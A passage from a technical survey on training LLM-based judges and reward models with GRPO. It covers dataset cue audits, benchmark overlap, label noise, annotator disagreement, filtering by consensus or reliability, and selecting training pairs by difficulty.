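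*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies the idea to judges trained with GRPO. It adds misleading cues to existing pairs, checks that the better answer is still better, and rewards the judge for choosing it anyway. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly writes new contrasting examples to penalize biases in reward models. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original pairs. During training, it edits answers without changing their meaning and gives less weight to pairs where the edits change the scalar model's preference.

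The reward can also depend on the judge's reasons. In one experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave each rollout

- −1 if its format was invalid,
- 0 if its verdict was wrong,
- 1 if its verdict was right, plus a bonus of up to 1 if its critique matched the main points of a human critique.

Two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters did better on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs with the bonus than without it. A correct guess still earns a reward of 1 under this scheme. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the verdict reward by a score for matching human reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reason earns nothing. Both methods need reasons written by people, which most datasets lack, so Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the reward on pairs without written reasons.

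### Auditing a dataset with a trivial classifier

The simplest way to find surface cues is to train a classifier that can't judge quality and measure how well it predicts the labels:

1. Put the answers in random order. For each pair, subtract B's features from A's, such as the number of words, headings, list items, code blocks and turns.
2. Within each source, fit a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs and test it on the rest. If it scores near 50%, these features give little away.
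3. Repeat with counts of individual words and tokens, including special tokens, and inspect the ones with the largest weights.
4. Read a sample of pairs with each strong cue and decide whether it bears on quality.

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs. In 300 of them, all from one source, the rejected answer contains a stray marker and is the longer answer 90% of the time. In the other 700 pairs, the chosen answer is the longer one 60% of the time. Three simple rules would match the labels this often:

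| Rule | Source with the marker | Other pairs | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 10% | 60% | 45% |
| Avoid the marker, otherwise guess | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| Avoid the marker, otherwise pick the longer answer | 100% | 60% | 72% |

Length barely predicts the label across the whole dataset, because chosen answers tend to be longer in one part and rejected answers tend to be longer in the other. Checking each source separately reveals both patterns. The 60% figure is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error for 700 pairs is about 1.9 percentage points.

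Whether 60% is too high depends on how accurate the judge is before training. If it already matches 80% of those labels, it gets more reward from reasoning than from following the length rule. If it matches only 55%, training will favor length. The classifier can also score high for a legitimate reason. In safety data, refusal phrases often predict the label because refusing was the right response.

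The same kind of test can expose a badly defined label. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* at first counted a public comment on a regulation as successful if any matching agency response reported a change. Comments with more matching responses had more chances to be counted as successful, and the number of responses alone scored 0.695 at predicting the label. Switching to a majority vote among the responses lowered that score to 0.589.

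Such a classifier can use the words themselves as features, but a person has to think of any others. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this step by having a language model propose patterns and write each one as a short yes-or-no check in code. They keep a pattern only if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in another. The second test matters because about five of every 100 useless patterns would pass a single uncorrected test at the usual 5% level by luck.

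A trained model may not use every cue in its data. To test this, Ravuru and Srivastava edit a cue out of an example without changing the meaning, then measure whether the model's prediction shifts. They tested ten cues on two small language models trained on the same sentence pairs. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six.

Researchers can also plant a cue on purpose. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds small blue diamonds to pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which the same model wrote both answers and only one is safe. In training, the safe answer tends to have more diamonds. In one test set the diamonds are assigned by coin flip, and in another the safe answer tends to have fewer. If a model is less accurate on the second test set than on the first, it has learned to count diamonds. The same design would work for a judge.

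### Overlap between training prompts and benchmarks

Benchmark scores can also be misleading if the judge trained on the benchmark's prompts. After Liu and colleagues released Skywork-80K, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 Magpie Ultra prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The team suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated the Magpie Ultra prompts, had trained on the benchmark's prompts. Magpie's method gives the model no topic, so the model may have reproduced prompts from its training data.

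A script looked for runs of more than seven words that appeared in both places:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork-80K, second version | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

In the first version, the matches covered about 22% of RewardBench's prompts. Liu and colleagues removed the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained their two scalar models. The models' scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference.

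A model that has trained on a prompt hasn't necessarily trained on the answers the benchmark pairs with it, and it needs those to remember the label. Some matches may be stock wording that many prompts share. The rise is small enough to be noise, though Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that differ from those in RewardBench. The cleaning left the stray marker in the remaining Magpie Ultra pairs because the script compared prompts and the marker was in the answers.

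In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues took a stricter precaution, removing from TIR-Judge's training data any prompt that shared a run of eight words or tokens with a benchmark. Such a filter catches copied prompts, but it can miss a paraphrase or the same math problem with new names and numbers.

A benchmark can influence a judge even if none of its prompts are in the training data. J1's training set and PPE Correctness both draw on the MATH dataset. They needn't share problems, because MATH has separate training and test sets, but practice on similar problems probably helps. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench accuracy to choose which version of each judge to report, so J1's RewardBench scores are likely to be a little high.

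## Wrong labels and contested pairs

Suppose two of three people prefer answer A to answer B. The dataset will probably store A as the chosen answer, but the vote alone doesn't show why the third person disagreed.

That person may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. The answers may be nearly equal in quality, so that each choice was nearly random. Or the annotators may have wanted different things, such as a short reply or a thorough one. Asking the same people again a week later would help distinguish these cases. A mistake would usually disappear, choices between near-equal answers would change at random, and people who wanted different things would repeat their choices. But most datasets record only one vote per person for each pair.

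The remedy for a disputed label depends on the cause. If an annotator made a mistake, the correct label can be restored. If the answers are nearly equal, the judge would learn little from the pair, so dropping it loses little. If annotators' values differ, no label is correct until someone decides whose preferences the judge should follow.

Slips are hard to catch, even for the person who makes them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and one praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate". Written reasons like those in HelpSteer3 may therefore reveal few misclicks, although Wu's participants couldn't see both answers while they wrote.

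Differences in taste seem to be more common than annotators' mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreements in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. It sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 38% of those in MultiPref. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 24% and 14%. Vague prompts played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements in each set. For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another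 about the causes.

### How often annotators agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. A weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The published values vary a great deal:

| Dataset | Kappa | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.27, weighted | All annotations |
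| HelpSteer2 | 0.39, weighted | All annotations |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.88, weighted | Annotations left after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.89, weighted | Annotations left after filtering |
| Plan-RewardBench | 0.71 to 0.86 | Pairs that had passed a panel of models |

The last row comes from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of AI agents' work with tools. Two people followed a written rubric for each type of task. They agreed most on whether an agent had properly refused an unsafe request and least on the quality of complex plans.

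Agreement values for the HelpSteer sets are high partly because of careful recruitment and partly because annotations that disagreed were removed. The unfiltered values better indicate how often another competent person would have reversed a label. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting cases where every preference was slight. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, which near-equal quality can't easily explain.

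Automatic estimates of label noise need more caution. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a tool that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworker data) and 48% of SHP (based on Reddit votes). A figure near 50% probably shows that the labels are hard to predict, which doesn't make them wrong. Such a tool can also miss mistakes that follow a consistent pattern. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months, although correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

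### What a reversed label does in GRPO

On a given pair, a reversed label pushes the judge exactly as hard as the correct label would have, but in the opposite direction. Reversing the label changes every reward r to 1 − r, which flips the sign of each rollout's distance from the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. For example, if seven of eight rollouts choose the truly better answer, the correct label gives each of those seven an advantage of about +0.38 and the eighth about −2.65. If the label is reversed, only the eighth rollout earns the reward, so its advantage is about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each.

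Since a unanimous group gives no push, wrong labels only do harm on pairs where the judge's rollouts disagree.

Now suppose that a random share e of all labels is reversed. Choosing the truly better answer earns 1 with probability 1 − e, and choosing the worse one earns 1 with probability e. The average reward gap between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

The gap is 0.8 with 10% of labels reversed, 0.4 with 30%, and 0 with 50%. Reversing a label only flips the signs of the advantages, so the average advantage shrinks by the same factor.

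Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how this kind of shrinkage affects a whole training run. In their theoretical model of GRPO, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy, as long as the gap stays positive. If the gap turns negative, training makes the model worse. They tested this by using artificially corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and training switched from improving the model to making it worse at about the predicted point.

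This is reassuring if the errors are random and plenty of correctly labelled pairs teach the same distinction. But Rad and colleagues assume that each reward is wrong with some probability, independently of the others. A reversed pair label makes the rewards for all eight rollouts wrong at once, and does so again whenever training returns to the pair. The judge can only learn the right answer to that pair from other pairs.

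The average can also hide errors that cluster on hard pairs. Suppose 80% of the pairs are easy and have 5% of their labels reversed, while the other 20% are hard and have 30% reversed. Overall, 10% of the labels are wrong, so the gap seems to be 0.8. But if every rollout already gets the easy pairs right, only the hard pairs change the judge, and their gap is 0.4. Keeping only pairs with middling pass rates can concentrate errors in the same way.

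Predictable errors are even worse. If annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of the pairs where the shorter one is truly better, then e is 0.6 and the gap is −0.2 for those pairs. The judge therefore learns to favor the longer answer in such pairs, however accurate the rest of the dataset is.

### Experiments with wrong labels

No published experiment appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a judge on data with a known share of labels reversed. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. Wu trained small scalar models on HH-RLHF with reversed labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also trained a scalar model, after replacing some of HelpSteer2's labels with random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement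 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) trained a math policy with GRPO on wrong answer keys.

| Experiment | Model trained | Wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Scalar models | 10% reversed at random | Accuracy 0.9 points lower |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Scalar model | 25% random | 80.4% on RewardBench |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Scalar model | 50% random | 75.7% on RewardBench |
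| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Scalar model | All random | 53.2% on RewardBench |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | Policy, DPO | 10% reversed at random | Accuracy 62.3%, from 63.3% |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | Policy, DPO | 10% reversed depending on length | Accuracy 51.7%, from 63.3% |
| Zhu and Kang | Math policy, GRPO | 10% wrong | Accuracy 1.5% lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Math policy, GRPO | All wrong | Accuracy 9.8% lower |

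A small share of random errors does little damage, as the formula suggests. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that scalar models lost little accuracy until 30–40% of the labels were reversed. But when the reversals depended on length, reversing 10% of the labels reduced the DPO model's accuracy to near chance. That result is probably noisy, since the same model scored slightly higher with 20% and 30% of such reversals, but it stayed far below its original accuracy. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise found standard DPO among the most fragile methods when the chance of a reversal depended on the example.

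Accuracy can also understate the harm. In Wu's experiment, reversing about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger halved the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The harm also depended on which labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. Real annotators presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so random reversals probably do less harm than real mistakes would.

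Zhu and Kang's results correct an earlier claim that GRPO hardly needs correct labels. Earlier researchers had trained a math model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys and found that at least 16% were right. With only the wrong keys, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with clean data, about the same as for a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. Five modified training methods, including some designed for noisy rewards, did no better than plain GRPO when half the keys were wrong.

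Judges are probably more sensitive to wrong labels than these math policies. A wrong answer key rewards only rollouts that make the same mistake, and often none do, so the policy doesn't change. A reversed pair label rewards every rollout that reaches the wrong verdict, whatever its reasoning. A judge trained entirely on reversed labels should therefore learn to pick the worse answer, which is much worse than learning only the format.

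When a question has a right answer, correcting labels by hand can make the trained model more accurate. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original version gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

### Dropping ties and split votes

The most common filter for human labels removes pairs on which the annotators didn't clearly agree. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues applied these rules:

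1. Three to five people score the pair, from −3 if Response 1 is much better to 3 if Response 2 is much better. The scale has no zero.
2. If anyone marks both responses as invalid, drop the pair.
3. Keep the three scores that are closest together and discard any others.
4. If those three still differ by more than 2, drop the pair.
5. Average them and round to the nearest whole number. A result of 0 is a tie. The public dataset includes ties, but Wang and colleagues left them out when training reward models.

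The rules can keep slight preferences, since three scores of 1 produce a label of 1, but they remove slight disagreements. Scores of −1, 1 and 1, for example, average 0.33, which rounds to zero, a tie. Three scores that favor different answers can pass the fourth rule only if each is −1 or 1, and their average then always rounds to zero. So in every pair used for training, the three remaining annotators prefer the same answer.

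With three annotators, that means the vote was unanimous. With five, the filter is far weaker. Because the scale has no zero, at least three of the five scores must favor the same response. Those three can't differ by more than 2, so the fourth rule can't remove the pair. Suppose the scores are −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2. The rules keep 1, 2 and 2 and store a label of 2, meaning Response 2 is better. The label doesn't reflect the two annotators who thought Response 1 was much better. The three remaining scores also agree well, which helps explain the high kappa.

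A stricter filter would drop slight preferences too, but this could remove useful pairs. HelpSteer3's multilingual part, where slight preferences are common, gave the best RM-Bench results of the HelpSteer sets, though its prompts and annotators also differed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a scalar model trained on only the strongest preferences fitted them very quickly and learned surface patterns.

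### Requiring other models to agree

A cheaper filter is to have a language model judge each pair and keep only the pairs where its verdict matches the label. RIGHTDIFF did this with a large Qwen model before training its judges. This removes more bad labels than good ones only if the model is more accurate than the annotators.

Suppose each pair has a right answer, the label is right with probability h, the model is right with probability t, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the label is right is

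h(1 − t) / [h(1 − t) + (1 − h)t]

If the annotators are right 70% of the time and the model 90%, only 21% of the labels that the model rejects are right, so dropping them makes sense. If the two are equally accurate, half of the rejected labels are right. If the annotators are more accurate, most of the rejected labels are right, and dropping them removes mostly good data.

Using several models gives stronger evidence, but less than it may seem. Plan-RewardBench had three models score each attempt at a task from 1 to 5. It sent an attempt to further review if the scores differed by 2 or more, if the models disagreed about a critical fault, or if candidates tied, and discarded the attempt if it remained ambiguous. It then paired strong attempts with weaker ones and kept a pair only if a separate comparison agreed with the scores.

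If three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, 98% of their unanimous verdicts will be right. If each is still right 80% of the time but the same trick fools all three on 10% of the pairs, with independent mistakes on the rest, only 86% of their unanimous verdicts will be right. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. It also found that rerunning one judge on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts, so some disagreements come only from random sampling.

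The measured gains from filters of this kind are mostly in scalar models. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 work, filtering by unaided models added almost nothing, but Liu and colleagues also reversed labels that their full procedure had rejected. Adding these pairs to the 26 million curated ones raised their best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. If the rejected labels had been random, reversing them would have gained nothing, so many were probably wrong, at least by the standards of those benchmarks. The older *Secrets of RLHF* study also improved a scalar model by reversing suspicious labels.

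### Weighting by annotator reliability

Instead of dropping a doubtful pair, one can give it less influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this in four steps:

1. For each annotator, estimate how often they vote for A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, B or a tie.
2. Use these estimates to infer the most likely true preference for each pair, then update the estimates, and repeat until they settle.
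3. Drop the pairs whose inferred preference is a tie.
4. Weight each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree.

The formula gives an evenly split pair a weight of one-half and a unanimous pair a weight of at most 1, so disagreement lowers a pair's influence by at most half.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also use the opinion of the model being trained. Say an annotator is usually right 80% of the time, but the model gives their chosen answer only a 10% chance of being better. The estimated probability that the label is right is

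(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

The training loss then gives the label a weight of 0.31 and the opposite label 0.69, so the annotator's vote counts against the answer they chose. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, by up to 7.0 points. Both methods were designed for DPO and similar algorithms, and neither paper trains a reasoning judge.

GRPO's normalization cancels the effect of such weights if they are applied to the rewards. Suppose the annotators split 3 to 2, and the judge earns 0.6 for the majority verdict and 0.4 for the other. After normalization, the advantages are the same as for a unanimous pair, where the rewards are 1 and 0. The weight has an effect only if it multiplies the advantages after normalization, or if training leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

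The same cancellation affects *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which adjusts rewards using known error rates. If labels are equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the adjustment only shifts and rescales the rewards, so standard GRPO would undo it when training a judge.

### A judge trained on the disputed pairs

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used disagreement in the opposite way to train a judge of stories. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers trained the judge to imitate that reasoning on the approximately 1,400 pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's label. They used the remaining pairs, where Gemini contradicted the screenwriter or itself, for GRPO with the human labels.

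A consensus filter would have discarded those remaining pairs, about two-thirds of the collection. Li and colleagues kept them because they trusted the screenwriters more than the model. On a separate test of 500 expert-labelled pairs, Gemini agreed with the experts only 60% of the time. If the screenwriters' labels are right 80% of the time, the formula above implies that a label Gemini disagrees with is still right 73% of the time. The judge can also learn things from these pairs that it couldn't learn by imitating Gemini.

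Li and colleagues were much stricter with labels that did not come from humans. They added story pairs labelled by several strong models, but kept a pair only if every model gave the same verdict with the stories in both orders.

GRPO raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 63.1% to 68.3%, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for a scalar model of the same size. The 7-billion and 14-billion versions gained 6.3 and 4.9 points. These results show that the recipe can work for judges trained by reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate the effect of keeping the disputed pairs, because no version was trained without them. An appendix also describes the data differently, with human judgments used for imitation and model consensus for GRPO.

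The method also depends on good human labels. Li and colleagues gave 1.5 times the usual weight to confident verdicts that disagreed with the label, so when the label is wrong and the judge is confidently right, training pushes the judge toward the wrong answer more strongly than usual. They note that people often disagree about creative writing, and some of the disputed labels may reflect one screenwriter's taste.

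### Does filtering erase minority views?

Many filters treat disagreement as a sign of error. If most disagreements are differences in taste or values, these filters remove the people who differ from the majority.

Suppose 20% of people prefer short answers to a certain kind of question, 80% prefer long ones, and three people vote on each pair. The majority vote favors the short answer in only 10.4% of pairs. If the dataset keeps only unanimous pairs, the label favors the short answer in only 1.5% of those that remain. A judge rewarded for matching the label on such pairs does best by choosing the long answer every time, so its choices never reflect the preference of the 20%.

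Reliability weights can do the same thing less visibly. Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has one true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Someone who consistently prefers short answers will often vote against that summary, so the method will rate them as unreliable and give their votes less weight on other questions too.

Zhang and colleagues found that scalar models trained on majority labels preferred one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't fix this. Language models used as judges also picked clear winners on divided pairs. They tended to penalize answers that asked the user to clarify a vague request, even though some people prefer such answers. A policy trained with such a judge would probably learn to stop asking for clarification.

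Separating the filters answers part of the objection. Storing the majority vote on a contested pair teaches the judge the majority's preference on that pair, but dropping the pair doesn't. The judge will still have to compare similar answers later, and it will then rely on its base model's preferences or on what it learned from clearer pairs. Some dissent is error, and removing a misclick doesn't exclude a legitimate point of view. Wu's experiment also suggests that people don't always hold their preferences firmly enough for a single vote to represent a value.

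One way to preserve the disagreement is to use soft labels, which record, for example, that 60% of annotators preferred A instead of only that A is better. With GRPO, giving the two verdicts rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 doesn't work, because normalization makes them equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0. Drawing one annotator's vote at random each time the pair comes up would reduce the average training signal toward A to 0.2 of its full strength, but the judge would still maximize its expected reward by choosing A every time.

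To learn how annotators split, the judge has to output the split. For example, it could output s, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A, and earn a reward of 1 − (s − v)², where v is 1 if the annotator voted for A and 0 if not. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the average reward is highest at s = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues partly achieved this with scalar models that output a range of scores instead of a single number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

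Reasoning models may be poor at predicting how annotators will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how annotators would split on hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2's chatbot answers. They compared reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On items where people were sharply divided, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of the comparisons. None of these models had been trained to predict disagreement, so a suitable reward might help, but training on single correct answers seems to be poor preparation.

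A simpler option is to let the judge declare a tie. If a tie always earns a reward of 0.6, the judge gets the highest expected reward by declaring one whenever its chance of matching the label is below 60%. The policy then isn't trained toward either answer, which suits near-equal answers and avoids taking sides when people's values differ. But a tie doesn't show whether the answers are nearly equal or people's values differ, so a policy trained this way won't learn to ask users which kind of answer they want.

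Training several judges keeps annotators' differing views separate. One judge could learn from people who like short answers and another from people who like long ones. Whoever trains the policy would then have to choose between the judges or combine them openly. This approach needs enough votes from each group and a record of who cast them. Most public datasets contain only the combined label, but Zhang and colleagues have released the individual annotations for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

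## Choosing pairs by difficulty

A judge learns nothing from a correctly labelled pair that it already gets right every time. Many recipes therefore select pairs by difficulty, usually measured by the judge's pass rate. This is the share of its rollouts on a pair whose verdict matches the label. If six of eight rollouts match, the estimated pass rate is 0.75.

The policy's pass rate measures how hard the prompt is to answer, not how hard the two answers are to compare. Few models may be able to solve a competition problem, but if one of the two answers breaks off in the middle, almost any judge will pick the other. A two-line birthday message is easy to write, yet two decent ones can be very hard to rank.

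In math and science, questions that are hard to solve often produce pairs that are hard to judge, because a judge that can't solve a problem has trouble telling which solution is right. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 checkable pairs, drawn from questions that the sampled policies got right only some of the time. This method selects questions by how hard they are for the policies and doesn't measure whether the pairs are hard for the judge.

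### When every rollout agrees

When all the rollouts in a GRPO group match the label, or all miss it, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns nothing from their verdicts, even though the group takes as much computation as any other.

In a group where a share p of the rollouts match, each match has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each miss one of −√(p/(1−p)). Ignoring the signs, the average size is

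p × √((1−p)/p) + (1−p) × √(p/(1−p)) = 2√(p(1−p))

This is 1 when half the rollouts match and still 0.66 when seven of eight do. The larger loss comes from unanimous groups, which become common as the pass rate rises:

| Judge's pass rate | Unanimous groups of 8 | 2√(p(1−p)) | Average advantage size over all groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
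| 0.95 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The values in the last column are lower than the formula gives because a small group often contains no instance of the rarer verdict. Pass rates below 0.5 mirror those above it, so a pair at 0.05 behaves like one at 0.95.

Larger groups waste fewer pairs. At a pass rate of 0.95, 81% of groups of four are unanimous, compared with 44% of groups of 16 and 19% of groups of 32. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a test of 1,483 pairs, Xu and colleagues got 40.9% of pairs right in both orders with groups of 16, 40.7% with 24, 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64. Their method splits each group between the two orders of the answers, so it may need larger groups than plain GRPO.

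Easy pairs cause a different problem when an algorithm normalizes rewards over a whole batch. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of training unstable in *R1-Reward*, which trains a judge of answers about images. If 255 of 256 rollouts in a batch match the label, the one miss gets an advantage of about −16. In a GRPO group of eight, the lowest possible advantage is −2.65. *R1-Reward* sets any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean to zero, so the judge gets no training signal from that miss.

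A middling pass rate can also result from position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer has a pass rate of 0.5 over both orders of a pair, so the pair looks ideal for training. But plain GRPO treats each order as a separate group, and the rewards within each group are identical, so they provide no training signal. This matters most on hard pairs, where Xu and colleagues found that judges' verdicts depend more on the order.

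J4R adds a second advantage, computed by pooling 16 rollouts from each order. A judge that always picks A gets +1 in the order where A is right and −1 in the order where it is wrong. J4R got 56.9% of JudgeBench pairs right in both orders, compared with 51.7% for plain GRPO trained on both orders separately. Using the joint advantage alone gave 49.1%, no better than the judge before training, so penalizing a judge that always picks A doesn't fully explain the gain.

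### Filtering before training

The most explicit difficulty filter for judges comes from RIGHTDIFF. Chen and colleagues first taught the judge its output format by imitation on 50,000 pairs, then had it give eight verdicts on each remaining pair. They kept the pairs where two to six verdicts matched the label and drew 5,000 of these for GRPO. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-to-six range and the same number of pairs for another judge, STEP-GRM.

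Measuring difficulty after the imitation stage makes sense because an untrained judge may fail to match the label only because it formatted its answer incorrectly. A pair can also look harder than it is if the judge runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, remove easy pairs but not hard ones, at two stages of training. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, first learns by imitating sampled judgments. For this stage, they sample three judgments per example, discard the wrong ones, and drop the example if all three are right. For the GRPO stage, they drop examples that another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, judges correctly in all three attempts. An example that this model judges correctly 80% of the time still has a 49% chance of being kept, and one it judges correctly 95% of the time has a 14% chance.

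For R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair up to three times, stopping when its judgment matched the label. For reinforcement learning, they used every pair that GPT-4o misjudged on its first attempt, including those it misjudged all three times. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes repeated attempts nearly identical, so the number of attempts probably adds little information about difficulty.

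A pass rate measured on one model may not reflect how hard a question is for another. In *LongZero* (2026), models write their own questions about long documents and keep the ones they answer inconsistently. Qwen3-8B kept 13.1% of its questions, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason kept 17.7%. GPT-4o's first attempts may be a similarly rough guide to which pairs are hard for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

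Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate of a pair's pass rate. The standard error is 0.18 when the true rate is 0.5. A pair with a true pass rate of 0.95 has a 6% chance of passing only two to six rollouts by luck and being selected. If most of the pool is that easy, such pairs can make up a sizable share of the selected pairs.

Measuring difficulty can take more generation than the training itself. RIGHTDIFF had at most 59,000 pairs left after the imitation stage, so eight verdicts on each would require up to 472,000 rollouts. One pass over the 5,000 selected pairs takes only 40,000. The measuring rollouts use less compute each because they need no gradient computation, but together they could still account for most of the compute in a short training run. Shuffling the pairs and stopping once 5,000 have qualified would save some of that compute.

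*LongZero* saves more by sampling in small waves. It keeps a question as soon as it has one right and one wrong answer, and drops it if a set number of answers all agree. With a limit of eight and one rollout at a time, a pair the judge gets right 50% of the time would need three rollouts on average, and one it gets right 95% of the time would need 6.8, so the savings are modest when most pairs are easy. The rule is also looser than RIGHTDIFF's, because it keeps pairs the judge gets right seven times out of eight.

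Some measures of difficulty need no rollouts. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the gap between a model's ratings of the two answers, which many datasets already store. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) uses the gap between two scores from a pretrained reward model. These gaps estimate how similar the answers are in quality, but a pair with a large gap may still be hard to judge, for example when one answer is a long proof with a single fatal error.

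### Filtering during training

The alternative is to measure difficulty with the rollouts that training needs anyway. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used variant of GRPO, calls this dynamic sampling:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for each prompt in a batch.
2. Discard the groups in which all rollouts are right or all are wrong.
3. Sample more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.
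4. Update the model on the full batch.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* trains its tool-using judge, TIR-Judge, this way, with eight rollouts per example. Each update then uses a full batch of mixed groups, and the current judge's rollouts determine which pairs are useful.

Discarding unanimous groups doesn't remove any verdict signal, because their advantages are already zero. Replacing them with mixed groups makes each update less noisy by giving it more useful groups, but sampling the replacements takes extra computation. In *Visual Parallel Search* (2026), which trains a model to find details in large images, a run with this filter discarded 1,048 groups and kept 688, or about 2.5 sampled groups for each one used. In a later run without the filter, 35.5% of groups had only correct answers, 4.75% had only wrong answers, and the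 rest were mixed.

*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) avoids that repeated waste by filtering its math, code and instruction-following prompts once in advance, keeping those with pass rates above 0 and no higher than 0.8. *DAPO* argues, however, that extra sampling needn't slow training much, since a batch often waits for its few longest rollouts anyway. How far this holds for judges depends on how much their reasoning varies in length.

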